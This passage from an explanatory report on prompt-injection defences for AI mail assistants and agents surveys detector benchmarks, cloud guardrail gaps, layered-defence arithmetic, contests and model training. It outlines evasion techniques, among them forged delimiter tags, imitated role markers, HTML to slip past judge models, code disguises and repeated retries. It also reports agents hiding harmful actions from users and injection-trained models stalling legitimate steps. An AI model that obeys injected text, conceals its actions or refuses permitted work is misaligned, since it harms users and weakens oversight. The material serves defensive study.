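Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, gave the attacker less information than Nasr and colleagues did. PIArena is a platform for testing attacks and defences on the same tasks, which the researchers built at Pennsylvania State University. Its adaptive attack starts with a planted request and ten ways of rewriting it, for example as an author's note or a system update. If none of the versions works, a language model revises them according to what happened:

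- If the defence blocked the attack, the next version is more discreet.
- If the model ignored the attack, the next version sounds more authoritative.
- If the reason is unclear, the attacking model works out what probably went wrong from the reply.

The attacker doesn't see a confidence score. Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, is both the model that writes the attacks and the target. The planted requests were for phishing links, advertisements, false notices that the user's access had run out and fake error messages. The table gives averages over 13 sets of tasks, including answering questions, summarising documents and completing code.

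| Detector | Score on ordinary tasks, no attack | Stock attack succeeded | Plain request succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 56% | 99% |
| Data Sentinel | 55% | 12% | 26% | 45% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 25% | 30% | 92% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 27% | 79% |
| Attention Tracker | 15% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The plain request, which doesn't try to override anything, got past PromptGuard and PIGuard slightly more often than the stock attack did. The stock attack is stronger when there is no defence, but it probably also gives a detector more to recognise.

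Attention Tracker looks for signs that the model's attention has moved away from its original instruction. It stopped nearly every attack, but only by rejecting most harmless material too. The application could not answer any questions in several of the question sets.

Data Sentinel's average makes it look stronger than it was. The adaptive attack succeeded 78 to 84 per cent of the time on the four sets of short documents. The attack succeeded less often on long documents, largely because Data Sentinel blocked them whether or not they contained an attack. On one task that involved finding the right passage in a long text, Data Sentinel cut the score from 100 to 8 per cent even when there was no attack.

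PIGuard lowered performance on PIArena's tasks by only two percentage points, but it caused almost half of the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo to fail. AgentDojo's agents read tool output, whereas most of PIArena's tasks use ordinary prose, so Shire and Kim's finding about structured text might explain part of the gap. A low false alarm rate on documents therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate for an agent.

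Geng and colleagues also ran the detectors on two older benchmarks with fixed attacks. All four cut the attack success rate from 44 per cent to zero on one benchmark, and PromptGuard, PIGuard and Attention Tracker cut it from 72 per cent to zero on the other. A vendor could accurately cite these results for PromptGuard, even though a small model with no access to its scores beat it 92 per cent of the time.

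Some attacks use false information and contain no instructions, and injection detectors aren't built to check whether a document is true. In another experiment, the researchers planted false information in documents that the model used to answer questions. The model gave the attacker's answer 81 per cent of the time, both with no defence and with PIGuard. PromptGuard lowered the rate to 74 per cent and Data Sentinel to 44 per cent.

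### When almost every message is harmless

Even a detector that performs well in tests can produce mostly false alarms, because few messages contain injections. Suppose a company's assistant reads one million messages, ten of which contain an injection. A detector that catches 90 per cent of injections and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless messages would catch about nine injections and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

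- It catches 10 × 0.9 = 9 injections and misses one.
- It flags 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 harmless messages.

The chance that a flagged message really contains an injection is therefore

P(injection | flag) = 9 / (9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0009,

or about one in 1,100. If someone spent a minute checking each flagged message, the work would take about 167 hours. If the company blocked them automatically instead, it would lose 10,000 legitimate messages in order to stop nine attacks. A false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would still give more than 100 false alarms for every injection caught.

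The figure of ten injections per million emails is invented, but it almost exactly matches the rate Khodayari and colleagues found in their web survey. Their keyword search will have missed some injections, and a company that someone is deliberately targeting would receive more than average.

An attacker can also keep trying against a detector that catches 90 per cent of attacks. Seven independent attempts would give about a 52 per cent chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52).

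Vendors' advice reflects their customers' dislike of false alarms. Google Cloud suggests starting Model Armor's injection filter at a medium threshold, and using the high one for applications such as Gemini Enterprise, its assistant for businesses. The high setting flags only near-certain attacks. That makes sense for a busy office, but the filter is then unlikely to flag an email about a made-up company procedure.

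### Filters that never receive the attack

A detector can't catch an email that the application doesn't send to it. Developers can easily get this wrong on Amazon Bedrock, where what the filter checks depends on how the application calls the model.

With InvokeModel, the application sends the model a single prompt, and the developer has to tag the parts that the prompt-attack filter should check. AWS warns that without tags the filter doesn't check for prompt attacks at all. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains that the other filters check the whole prompt when there are no tags. A developer who tests an untagged application with hate speech will see the guardrail block it, and could easily conclude that the prompt-attack filter is working too.

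Adding tags creates a different gap, because the guardrail then skips everything outside them. AWS gives the example of an application that combines a system prompt, search results from trusted sources and a user's question, and suggests that checking only the question may be enough. But if an attacker can edit any of the documents in the search results, an indirect injection placed there goes unchecked. *Defending a Bedrock App Against Prompt Injection*, on the developer blog Barking Iguana, describes such a case, in which a partner's edit to a help article includes an instruction for the assistant to issue a refund, written in white text on a white background. For the guardrail to check the retrieved articles, developers would have to tag them as well.

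Like other delimiters, these tags need a fresh random ending for every request, because an attacker who forges a closing tag can put the rest of the attack where the filter won't check it.

With the Converse method, the application sends structured messages and the model can call tools. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* states that a guardrail attached to such a call does not check three things: the results that tools return, the definitions of the tools, and the arguments the model supplies when it calls one. If the mail assistant fetched its messages through a tool, the consequences would be serious:

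1. The guardrail checks the employee's request for a summary, which is harmless.
2. A tool returns the attacker's email, and the guardrail doesn't check it.
3. The model calls the send-mail tool with the attacker's address and the stolen text, and the guardrail doesn't check those either.
4. The guardrail checks the finished summary, which may be perfectly good.

Developers can fill this gap themselves. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a separate check that an agent can run at any step. The check returns a score between 0 and 1 but doesn't block anything, so the application needs its own code to act on the score.

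Microsoft's document shield can check tool responses if the developer selects them. The developer also chooses whether the service blocks a detected attack or only records it and lets it reach the model. For false alarms, Microsoft advises developers to switch from blocking to recording, or to consider exempting trusted sources. Both will reduce complaints, but exempting a trusted source is risky if outsiders can write to it, as they often can with support tickets.

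Google Cloud recommends starting with a similar mode, "inspect only", to see how much Model Armor would block. If a team forgets to change the setting, attacks won't be blocked, and the team will have a useful record of them only if logging is turned on. Model Armor also doesn't decode text in Base64 and similar formats, which many language models can read. It checks each prompt and response separately, so it may miss an attack spread over several messages.

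### What detectors are good for

Detectors are easy to add because they don't require any change to the model, and they can stop people who copy an attack from the internet. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tested, but still call detectors useful but limited for this reason. The web survey suggests that such copying is common.

How much a detector helps against copied attacks depends on the product and the setting. When Geng and colleagues ran AgentDojo's stock attack against agents using GPT-4o, it succeeded 42 per cent of the time with no defence, 32 per cent with Data Sentinel, 22 per cent with PromptGuard and 15 per cent with PIGuard. PromptGuard did better here than in Nasr and colleagues' tests on Gemini. A company can't predict from either study how well a detector will work with its own model and mail.

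Alarms can also reveal an attacker's earlier attempts, even when the detector misses the final attack. Somebody has to read the alarms, so this works best when few of them are false.

When a detector flags an email, the application could still show it to the employee but keep it away from the assistant. A false alarm would then be a minor nuisance, because the employee would only have to read one message without a summary. A genuine attack that was flagged would never reach the model.

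Google Cloud advises customers to test their settings on a representative set of good and bad examples before relying on them. For a mail assistant, the good examples should include the company's own routine mail, especially messages that announce procedures or ask for files. The bad examples should arrive by email in the normal mailbox, because pasting them into the detector's test page would not show whether the application sends incoming mail to the detector.

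## Does stacking several weak defences make a strong one?

Markers, filters and detectors each stop some attacks and miss others, so most guides advise developers to use several at once. Security engineers call this defence in depth. It can make an attack much harder, but the benefit depends on whether the layers miss different attacks or the same ones.

### The case for layers and its arithmetic

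An attacker has to get a single email past every layer of a well-defended mail assistant. Getting past one layer can make another harder to beat, since wording mild enough to avoid a detector may be too weak to redirect the model. Extra layers also protect against mistakes, such as a filter that somebody forgot to turn back on, and give the company more chances to notice the attempt.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the argument as arithmetic, after remarking that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". If layer *i* misses an attack with probability *m*ᵢ and the layers fail independently, the attack gets past all *n* of them with probability

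*m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ

Three layers that each stop 90 per cent of attacks would then let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. Without independence, the formula for layers A, B and C is

P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A missed) × P(C misses | A and B missed)

If the same phrasing defeats all three layers, the last two factors equal 1, and the stack lets through 10 per cent of attacks, the same as one layer.

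An invented example shows how quickly the benefit can shrink between these extremes. Suppose 90 per cent of attacks use stock phrases, and each layer misses 2 per cent of these. The other 10 per cent look like routine business, and each layer misses 82 per cent of those. Each layer still stops 90 per cent of attacks overall. Suppose also that the layers fail independently within each kind of attack.

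| Attacks sent | Get past one layer | Get past three layers |
|---|---|---|
| The mix, if every attack were equally hard to catch | 10% | 0.1% |
| The mix, with disguised attacks harder to catch | 10% | 5.5% |
| Disguised attacks only | 82% | 55% |

The layers in this example share no code and don't influence one another, but disguised attacks are hard for all of them to stop, so they fail on the same attacks. An attacker who discovers this will send only disguised attacks.

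Software engineers ran into a similar problem with multi-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program in the hope that their mistakes won't coincide. According to *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), Knight and Leveson studied such programs and found that the mistakes were not independent.

Stacking detectors also raises the number of false alarms. If three detectors each flag 5 per cent of harmless messages, and their mistakes are independent, about 14 per cent of harmless messages (1 − 0.95³) will trigger at least one. An assistant that handles 200 harmless messages a day would then block about 29 of them instead of 10. Blocking a message only when all three detectors flag it would reduce false alarms, but an attacker would then need to fool only one detector.

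### Why similar models miss the same attacks

Many of the usual layers depend on language models. A role statement and a marker both rely on the mail assistant's own model, so an email that misleads that model may defeat both. Detectors are often similar too. Nasr and colleagues note that Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard all use the same BERT-based approach. An email about a made-up company procedure looks unlike most known attacks, so all three could easily miss it.

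Buying the layers from different companies may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models from the same developer or with the same base architecture overlapped more, but so did accurate models in general. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which could weaken panels of models acting as judges.

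*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasting is a very different task from spotting an injection, so we can't use these figures to predict how strongly two detectors' errors will correlate.

Direct measurements of defences are scarce. The closest earlier one that *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* describes tested a seven-layer stack against jailbreaks, with every layer tested on the same model. The apparent link between particular layers depended on how the researchers labelled the results, so they concluded that their data couldn't explain the link. There is good reason to expect model-based layers to share failures, but there is no reliable number to put into the formula.

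Layers can also fail together for reasons unrelated to models. If an application never sends tool results to its guardrail, as can happen on Amazon Bedrock, two more detectors at the same point will also miss a hostile email in those results.

### What repeated attempts do to the odds

An attacker who keeps trying is more likely to get through, whether they face one defence or several. If a single defence misses 1 per cent of attacks, 100 independent tries have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. If three truly independent layers each miss 10 per cent, a single try has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting through all three, but the chance of at least one success rises to 10 per cent over 100 tries and 63 per cent over 1,000.

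That is a real gain, but it depends on the attacker having to beat all three layers at once. If error messages reveal which layer blocked an email, the attacker may be able to beat them one at a time. At an average of ten tries per layer, this would take about 30 tries instead of 1,000.

OWASP's cheat sheet bases its warning about persistent attackers on a study of jailbreaking. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took 159 harmful requests and randomly altered each, for example by scrambling letters or switching capitals. They sent new versions until the model complied or they reached 10,000 attempts, without using earlier failures to choose the next version. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered request worked 0.6 per cent of the time, but the success rate was 41 per cent with 100 altered versions and 78 per cent with 10,000.

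Those models are long out of date, but later work has repeated the attack and refined the explanation. Hughes and colleagues had fitted a power law, −log(ASR) = *aN*⁻ᵇ, where ASR is the attack success rate and *N* the number of tries. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes it after attacking five models with downloadable weights, mostly by adding noise to their internal representation of the prompt. Biroli starts from the chance *p* that one try works on a given request, and averages over all the requests:

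ASR(*N*) = average of [1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ]

Because *p* varies from request to request, the exponent changes as *N* grows. Averaging *p* across requests also limits what we can conclude from the 63 per cent figure. If one request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, the average chance per try is still 1 per cent, but trying each request 100 times succeeds no more often than trying it once.

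Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, ran the random-change attack on three small open-weight models. With 100 tries per request, it succeeded on 89, 92 and 62 per cent of requests when the models were undefended, but on at most 3 per cent against SAGE, which asks the model to assess a request before answering it. The researchers then disguised the requests as a programming task. A single try with this disguise succeeded against SAGE at most 4.7 per cent of the time. With 100 tries, it succeeded on 67, 22 and 15 per cent of requests, or 24, 8 and 1 per cent counting only answers with usable detail.

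The same study shows why the percentage of tries a defence blocks can mislead. On Gemma 2 9B, SAGE blocked 99.8 per cent of tries and a separate classifier blocked 95.6 per cent. Yet an attacker who had 100 tries at each request succeeded on 12 of 100 requests against SAGE and 10 against the classifier. The classifier's roughly 440 misses all fell on the same ten requests, while SAGE's roughly 20 were spread over 12.

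SAGE's verdict comes from the model it protects, whose randomness means that retrying the same text can produce a different verdict. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend screening with a separate call that always returns the same verdict on the same text. They didn't measure how much delay or how many false refusals this would add.

### Stacks under attack

The best evidence for combining weak measures comes from Deep and colleagues, who stacked all five of their input and prompt defences. On its own, each defence let the attacker score 0.9 or more after between 390 and 2,770 attacks. Only 23 of the 5,000 attacks on the stack leaked anything, and the highest score was 0.10. A single secret scores 0.30, so no reply was scored as containing a secret.

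This was one campaign on one model. The single defences also leaked almost nothing until they suddenly failed, so the stack might have failed too in a longer campaign.

With an output filter added, the stack leaked nothing in 5,000 attacks. But nothing leaked with the filter alone either, so the experiment can't show that the other five measures added anything to the filter.

Nasr and colleagues are more pessimistic. They write that stacking detectors doesn't solve the underlying problem, and that their attacks still got through several guardrails combined. This is weaker evidence than their results for single defences, because they give no success rate for the combinations and say they mainly tested each defence in isolation.

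However, their tests of prompting include a simple stack. Adding spotlighting or a sandwich to Meta SecAlign's training against injection didn't lower the automated search's success rate, which was 96 per cent without either and 99 per cent with one of them. Layering may have helped less here than it did for the chatbot because a hostile request can look like part of an agent's normal work.

*DefenseComposer* (2026) reports a smaller test on agents, which paired each of 13 defences with another and used attacks written to target each of the 13. In only 130 runs of each kind, the same attacks succeeded ten times with no defence (7.7 per cent) and three times against the pairs (2.3 per cent). A looser measure, which also counts state-changing tool calls that miss the attacker's exact goal, fell only from 40.0 to 35.4 per cent. In one case, the agent completed a transaction when the defences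 ran one at a time, but a full stack made it produce a malformed tool call.

### Microsoft's mail-assistant contest

LLMail-Inject, the public contest described earlier, let people attack single defences and a stack of them in the same setting. The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*. Entrants knew which defence they faced, and there were five possibilities:

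- spotlighting, which marked the emails as data
- Prompt Shields, Microsoft's text classifier
- TaskTracker, a classifier that looks in the model's internal states for signs that it has drifted from its task
- a language model acting as a judge
- all four together

Each defence was tested on two models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o-mini to prioritise some instructions over others, so even a "single" defence on that model added to an existing one. Combining the defences and models with four scenarios produced 40 levels, eight of which used all the defences together.

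Entrants made 370,724 attempts in the first phase. The winner, who worked alone, solved 36 levels, as did the runners-up, and the next two teams solved 35 each. Only 32 levels had a single defence, so each of these four teams must have beaten the full stack on at least three levels. Because a level counted as solved after one success, the totals show that determined people can beat the stack, but not how much longer it takes than beating one defence. Microsoft's announcement gives no success rates that would allow this comparison.

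One prizewinner's account shows how an attacker can adjust to several layers of defence. Tsun-Han Chiang, of Trend Micro, found that imitating the special markers models use to separate roles made attacks more effective, but that a judge model would detect the imitations. To get past the judge, Chiang then tried HTML, which contains many of the same symbols.

The stack may have been easier to beat in the contest than it would be in practice, because entrants could first work on each defence separately. But entrants couldn't read the assistant's replies, which made attacks harder. The winner pointed out that a real attacker would test on their own account first.

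The second phase began in March 2025 with two of the original scenarios and stronger defences. Microsoft added input sanitisation and a blocklist designed to catch successful entries from the first phase and paraphrases of them. It also updated Prompt Shields, TaskTracker and the judge's instructions, and changed the system prompt and the user's request to discourage the model from obeying emails. Based on Abdelnabi and colleagues' total for both phases, the second added about 91,000 attempts. Their published dataset contains 208,095 unique attacks.

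All these defences examine text or try to influence how the model treats it. None restricts who the assistant can send mail to, so the contest can't show how a stack performs when one layer limits what the assistant can do.

### When another layer is worth adding

A developer can estimate how much a new layer would help by testing it on attacks that got past the existing ones. A second detector might stop 90 per cent of all attacks but only 20 per cent of those that the first one missed, and it would add false alarms of its own. The developer should then adapt the attacks to the complete stack and run some ordinary tasks through it, because defences can interfere with one another.

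Layers with different weaknesses should do better on such a test. On Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang and colleagues found that SAGE failed mainly when they disguised the request as code, while a classifier failed mainly when the text varied from one try to the next. An attack on both would probably need the disguise and the variation to work in the same message.

A layer that doesn't depend on a model's judgement can add more protection, because rewording the email doesn't change what that layer allows. Suppose a message about a made-up procedure gets past the mail assistant's role statement, markers and detector. If code lets the assistant write only to addresses the employee has named, the assistant still can't send anything to the attacker's address. The other three layers remain useful against attacks this rule doesn't cover, such as a message that makes the summary false.

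## How much protection does a newer or specially trained model give?

A company can change the model inside the mail assistant instead of adding layers around it. IBM's *How to prevent prompt injection attacks* recommends timely updates, giving the example that GPT-4 is less susceptible to injection than GPT-3.5. The page cites no measurement, and both models are now several generations old. Newer and specially trained models often resist ready-made attacks much better than older ones, but persistent attackers still succeed.

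Greater general ability doesn't by itself make a model more resistant to prompt injection. Shi and colleagues have attacked successive versions of Gemini since early 2024, and the models became far more capable over that time without a similar improvement in resistance.

A weak model can also look safer than it is. In the same tests, the attacker's text often contained a placeholder and an instruction to replace it with the user's private data. Models frequently emailed the placeholder itself instead of the data. Those attacks failed only because the models made a mistake that a more capable successor might not make.

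### How developers train a model to resist

One method, called "instruction hierarchy", teaches the model to rank instructions by source. Developers train it on examples in which a low-ranked source, such as a retrieved email, contradicts a higher-ranked one, such as the system prompt, and reward answers that obey the higher-ranked source. Developers can also request this behaviour by stating priority levels in a prompt, but training changes the model's parameters to make it more likely. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) groups the method with other attempts to strengthen the boundary between instructions and data. OpenAI used the method for GPT-4o-mini.

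StruQ, short for "structured queries", comes from the University of California, Berkeley. It gives instructions and data separate channels. On the mail assistant, it would work as follows:

1. The application puts the employee's request in an instruction section and the emails in a data section, with reserved tokens marking each.
2. It deletes any reserved tokens from the emails, so an attacker can't forge the boundary.
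3. The model answers the request and ignores instructions in the data section, because its developers have trained it on examples of exactly that.

IBM notes that an organisation has to fine-tune a model to use this method, and that it suits applications with a fixed task better than open-ended chatbots. The model also receives the two channels as a single sequence of tokens, so keeping them separate depends on the model behaving as it did in training.

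SecAlign uses preference training. For each input *x* that contains an injection, the developers supply a good answer *y*⁺, which does the user's task, and a bad answer *y*⁻, which follows the injection. Training then minimises

−log σ( β [ log( π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original, β controls how close the model stays to that copy, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one. Meta SecAlign, a later version, is a family of models with downloadable weights.

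Adversarial training puts an attacker into the process. In its full form, the attacker looks for the most damaging text *a* at every step, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters θ to limit the damage:

min over θ of the average, over inputs *x*, of [ max over *a* of loss(θ, *x* ⊕ *a*) ]

Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson from image recognition, where researchers spent years on the same problem. Training models on a fixed set of attacks failed once attackers adapted. Searching for new attacks throughout training gave meaningful protection, but only against the kinds of attack that the search covered.

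### Trained models under attack

Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ by following its developers' evaluation, in which the attacker tries to make the model output a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. Their reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case they tried, without forging the reserved tokens. Most of the attacks imitated a system prompt in ordinary words. One claimed that the software receiving the answer expected a particular word on the first line. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a passage's style can matter more than its tags.

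Meta SecAlign's developers reported that 2 per cent of AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against the model. An automated search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against it in 96 per cent of scenarios.

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) show in *PISmith* that weaker tests can easily miss a failure like this. They trained a small language model to write injections, rewarding it 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The attacker had access only to the target's replies. Nearly all early attempts fail against a strong defence, and standard reinforcement learning then concentrates on the few phrasings that happened to work, so the attacks become almost identical and the attacker stops improving. To prevent this, the researchers rewarded variety whenever the attacks became too alike and gave rare successes more weight.

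The table gives results for the smaller version of Meta SecAlign, which has 8 billion parameters. They are averages over the 13 sets of tasks in PIArena, the testing platform from the same university.

| Attack | Success per attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4% | Not reported |
| Stock template | 7% | Not reported |
| PIArena's adaptive attack | 21% | Not reported |
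| Standard reinforcement learning | 5% | 13% |
| RL-Hammer, an earlier trained attacker | 48% | 70% |
| PISmith | 87% | 100% |

A developer who tested this model with standard reinforcement learning could have reported that it withstood a trained attacker 95 per cent of the time. Yin and colleagues trained the better attacker on only 100 question-answering examples, and it also worked on the other 12 sets of tasks. With 300 more varied examples, its success rate per attempt rose from 87 to 99 per cent.

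They left this model out of their AgentDojo tests because it performed too poorly as an agent, so it would be a bad choice for the mail assistant anyway. Nasr and colleagues' search defeated the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters.

### Google's training of Gemini

For Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues used stronger attacks as training material:

1. They created synthetic conversations in which the model had tools and access to private information, such as a passport number.
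2. They ran automated attacks on those conversations and used the successful ones as patterns for thousands more.
3. They obtained a safe answer to each attack by adding a warning to the prompt. They kept only answers that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked.
4. They fine-tuned the model on the attacks and safe answers, and added further training by reinforcement learning.

They then ran new attacks on the finished model. Each attack had to produce a single email that would extract a passport number from unseen conversations. The success rate is the share of those conversations in which the best email worked. This test is hard for the attacker because the same email has to work on many different users.

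In the TAP attack, one model writes injections while another criticises them and discards the weak ones. Actor-critic works similarly but also uses the target's probability of making the tool call the attacker wants. Beam search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that make that call more likely. The training data included attacks that used the email tool but none that used the calendar tool.

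| Attack | Email tool, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

Attack success fell by about 47 percentage points on average, but beam search accounts for most of that fall. TAP, which writes readable text and sees only the model's output, still worked in more than half of the email conversations and nearly all the calendar ones. The two versions of Gemini also differ in many ways besides this training, so the table can't isolate the training's effect. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made it easier to attack in ordinary language.

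The researchers acknowledge that a static test alone would have led them to overestimate Gemini 2.5's resistance. When they replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the attacks' success rate fell from 92 per cent on the old model to 18 per cent on the new one.

They also combined the training with a warning, placed after the retrieved text, that told the model not to expose the user's private information. TAP's success rates on the calendar task were:

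- 94.6 per cent with the training alone
- 10.8 per cent with the warning alone, on Gemini 2.0
- 6.2 per cent with both

The combination did best, which Shi and colleagues present as support for defence in depth, but most of the protection seems to have come from about one sentence of prompt text. This warning worked better than most prompt wording in other studies, probably because it named exactly what the model must not do. A mail assistant couldn't always use it, since employees sometimes want to send private information to people they trust. The researchers also think the warning may be overfitted to simple attacks that need only one extra tool call.

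All these tests used the smaller "Flash" models without the other safeguards in Google's products. The attack methods were the same ones used to generate the training data, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar method.

### Training a model to check its own actions

Many successful injections present a harmful action as a necessary part of the job, so looking for text that resembles an attack doesn't help much. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to compare each planned action with the user's request, which attackers can't change however they word the email.

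After every tool result, their model writes out its reasoning before it acts. It has to identify any attempt in the result to divert it, then confirm that its next tool calls follow from the user's request alone. On the mail assistant, sending an email because of a made-up company procedure should fail this check even if the model doesn't recognise that the procedure is false, because a summary doesn't require sending mail.

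The method, called RETA, also needs varied attacks to learn from. In a pilot, the researchers added examples from an attacker they had trained only to succeed. Its attacks clustered around two templates, and the success rate of one unfamiliar type of attack against the defended model rose from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent. The researchers therefore gave the attacker a bonus for strategies unlike those it had already found.

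The next table compares versions of Qwen3-4B, a small model with downloadable weights, under an automated search with the settings that Nasr and colleagues used.

| Training | Ordinary tasks completed | Search succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 57.5% |
| Static attacks only | 44.3% | 50.0% |
| Varied attacks | 55.7% | 17.5% |
| Varied attacks and reasoning (RETA) | 60.8% | 7.5% |

Training on static attacks gave the model almost no protection and made it much worse at its normal tasks. RETA did far better on both counts. With RETA, the average success rate across six adaptive attacks was 2.9 per cent on this model and 3.8 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B.

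These are the most encouraging figures for any trained model here, but the test was small and its attacks were fairly weak. He and colleagues ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, so 7.5 per cent means three successes. Against Qwen3-4B with no defence, the six attacks succeeded in only 32 per cent of cases on average, even though the researchers had picked cases they knew to be vulnerable. By comparison, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in between 75 and 100 per cent of undefended scenarios on the models they tested.

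Meta SecAlign shows the same difference. Attacks on it succeeded 12.5 per cent of the time on average in this study and 96 per cent of the time under Nasr and colleagues' search. PISmith was one of the six attacks, so the effort behind an attack may matter as much as the method. Until somebody attacks RETA as hard, the two sets of results don't show that it would hold up better.

When RETA failed, the model sometimes wrote that a request was untrusted but carried it out anyway. He et al. attribute this to rewards that depended mainly on the final outcome and not on whether each action matched the reasoning before it. In Paeng's experiment with product recommendations, a model similarly recognised an injection, but the injection still changed its answer.

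### What resistance costs in ordinary work

RETA's check assumes that the user's request is enough to justify every action, but often it isn't, because tool results can contain legitimate instructions. *RAISED* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to change a password and tells it to complete the task without help. The service sends a verification code. An undefended model finds the code and finishes the task, but a model trained to resist injection stops and asks the user for the code.

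Both fine-tuning and preference training produced failures of this kind, probably because they penalise the model for following hostile instructions in tool results but give it few examples where following a tool result is right. A mail assistant trained this way might fail to book a meeting because it ignores the organiser's emailed instruction to use a form.

*RAISED* proposes training that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. A frozen copy of the model completes a task without any injection, and the researchers record its probabilities *q*ᵢ for each next token. They then train a second copy on the same task, sometimes with an injection added to a tool result, to minimise

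Σᵢ KL( *q*ᵢ ‖ *p*(· | *h*ᵢ′) )

Here *h*ᵢ′ is the text so far, with or without the injection, *p* is the second copy's prediction, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The model learns to act as if the injection were absent while still using the rest of the tool result.

On AgentDojo, this method cut the success rate of attacks on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from 39.5 to 1 per cent, and the model completed ordinary tasks less often by one percentage point. A newer form of SecAlign resisted the attacks equally well but lowered task completion by seven points. The attacks were static, so the 1 per cent is comparable with the 2 per cent that Meta SecAlign's developers reported before an adaptive attacker succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

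Google's experience suggests that a large commercial model can avoid the loss. Shi and colleagues found no noticeable decline in Gemini 2.5's general performance, and a public ranking based on user preferences placed it alongside other leading models. However, that ranking mostly reflects chat, so it might not show an agent's reluctance to take a step that an email legitimately requires.

### How far commercial models differ

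Yin and colleagues also attacked three of OpenAI's cheaper models on AgentDojo. They first trained the attacker only on the benchmark's office tasks, and later gave it more varied material for a second attempt on GPT-5-nano.

| Model | Best stock template | PISmith, one attempt | PISmith, at least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20% | 64% | 81% |
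| GPT-5-nano | 2% | 24% | 38% |
| GPT-5-nano, more varied attacker training | Not applicable | 52% | 75% |

These results give some support to the advice to update. GPT-5-nano stopped almost every stock attack and did much better than the two older models against the same trained attacker. But GPT-4.1-nano was no safer than GPT-4o-mini, and a better-prepared attacker removed most of GPT-5-nano's advantage.

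As with repeated jailbreak attempts, GPT-5-nano's average attack success rate per attempt hides differences between cases. If the attack had the same 24 per cent chance of succeeding in every case, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed in about 94 per cent of cases (1 − 0.76¹⁰), but the actual figure was 38 per cent. The attack consistently failed in some cases and succeeded on about 63 per cent of attempts in the rest (0.24 ÷ 0.38). A model with a low average rate may still be easy to attack on the one task a company uses it for.

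Deep and colleagues compared three larger models as chatbots guarding secrets, with each supplier's default safety settings on and no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all their secrets within 10 rounds (100 attacks). Claude Sonnet 4.6's worst leak, a single reply containing all three secrets, took 300 rounds (3,000 attacks). Gemini lasted about as long when its prompt had security rules at both ends, which was the most durable single prompt defence in the study.

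The comparison favours Claude less clearly than it seems to. Each model attacked itself, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because it was less skilled at writing attacks or less willing to write them. Claude also leaked something about as often as Gemini (23 and 20 per cent), so it differed mainly in how long it kept the complete set of secrets. A fairer comparison would use the same attacker against every model. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) addresses this problem with an adaptive method that isolates one variable at a time, drawn from a study of 14 models.

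The security company Gray Swan ran a public contest with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes in which people attacked a wider range of models. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* reports more than 272,000 attempts, with some successes against every model. Entrants had to make an agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. The accompanying paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, explains that users tend to see only an agent's final reply. An employee who receives a normal summary from the mail assistant has no reason to suspect that it has also forwarded a message.

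A company choosing between models should therefore check how many attempts, which tools and what kind of attackers were used to measure any injection rate that a supplier quotes. It can learn more by running the same adaptive attacker against each model in its own mail system and counting how many ordinary tasks each one completes. It should repeat the test before every upgrade, because a new version may follow an attacker's instructions more competently than the old one.

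## Is an attacker who adapts a fair test of everyday advice?

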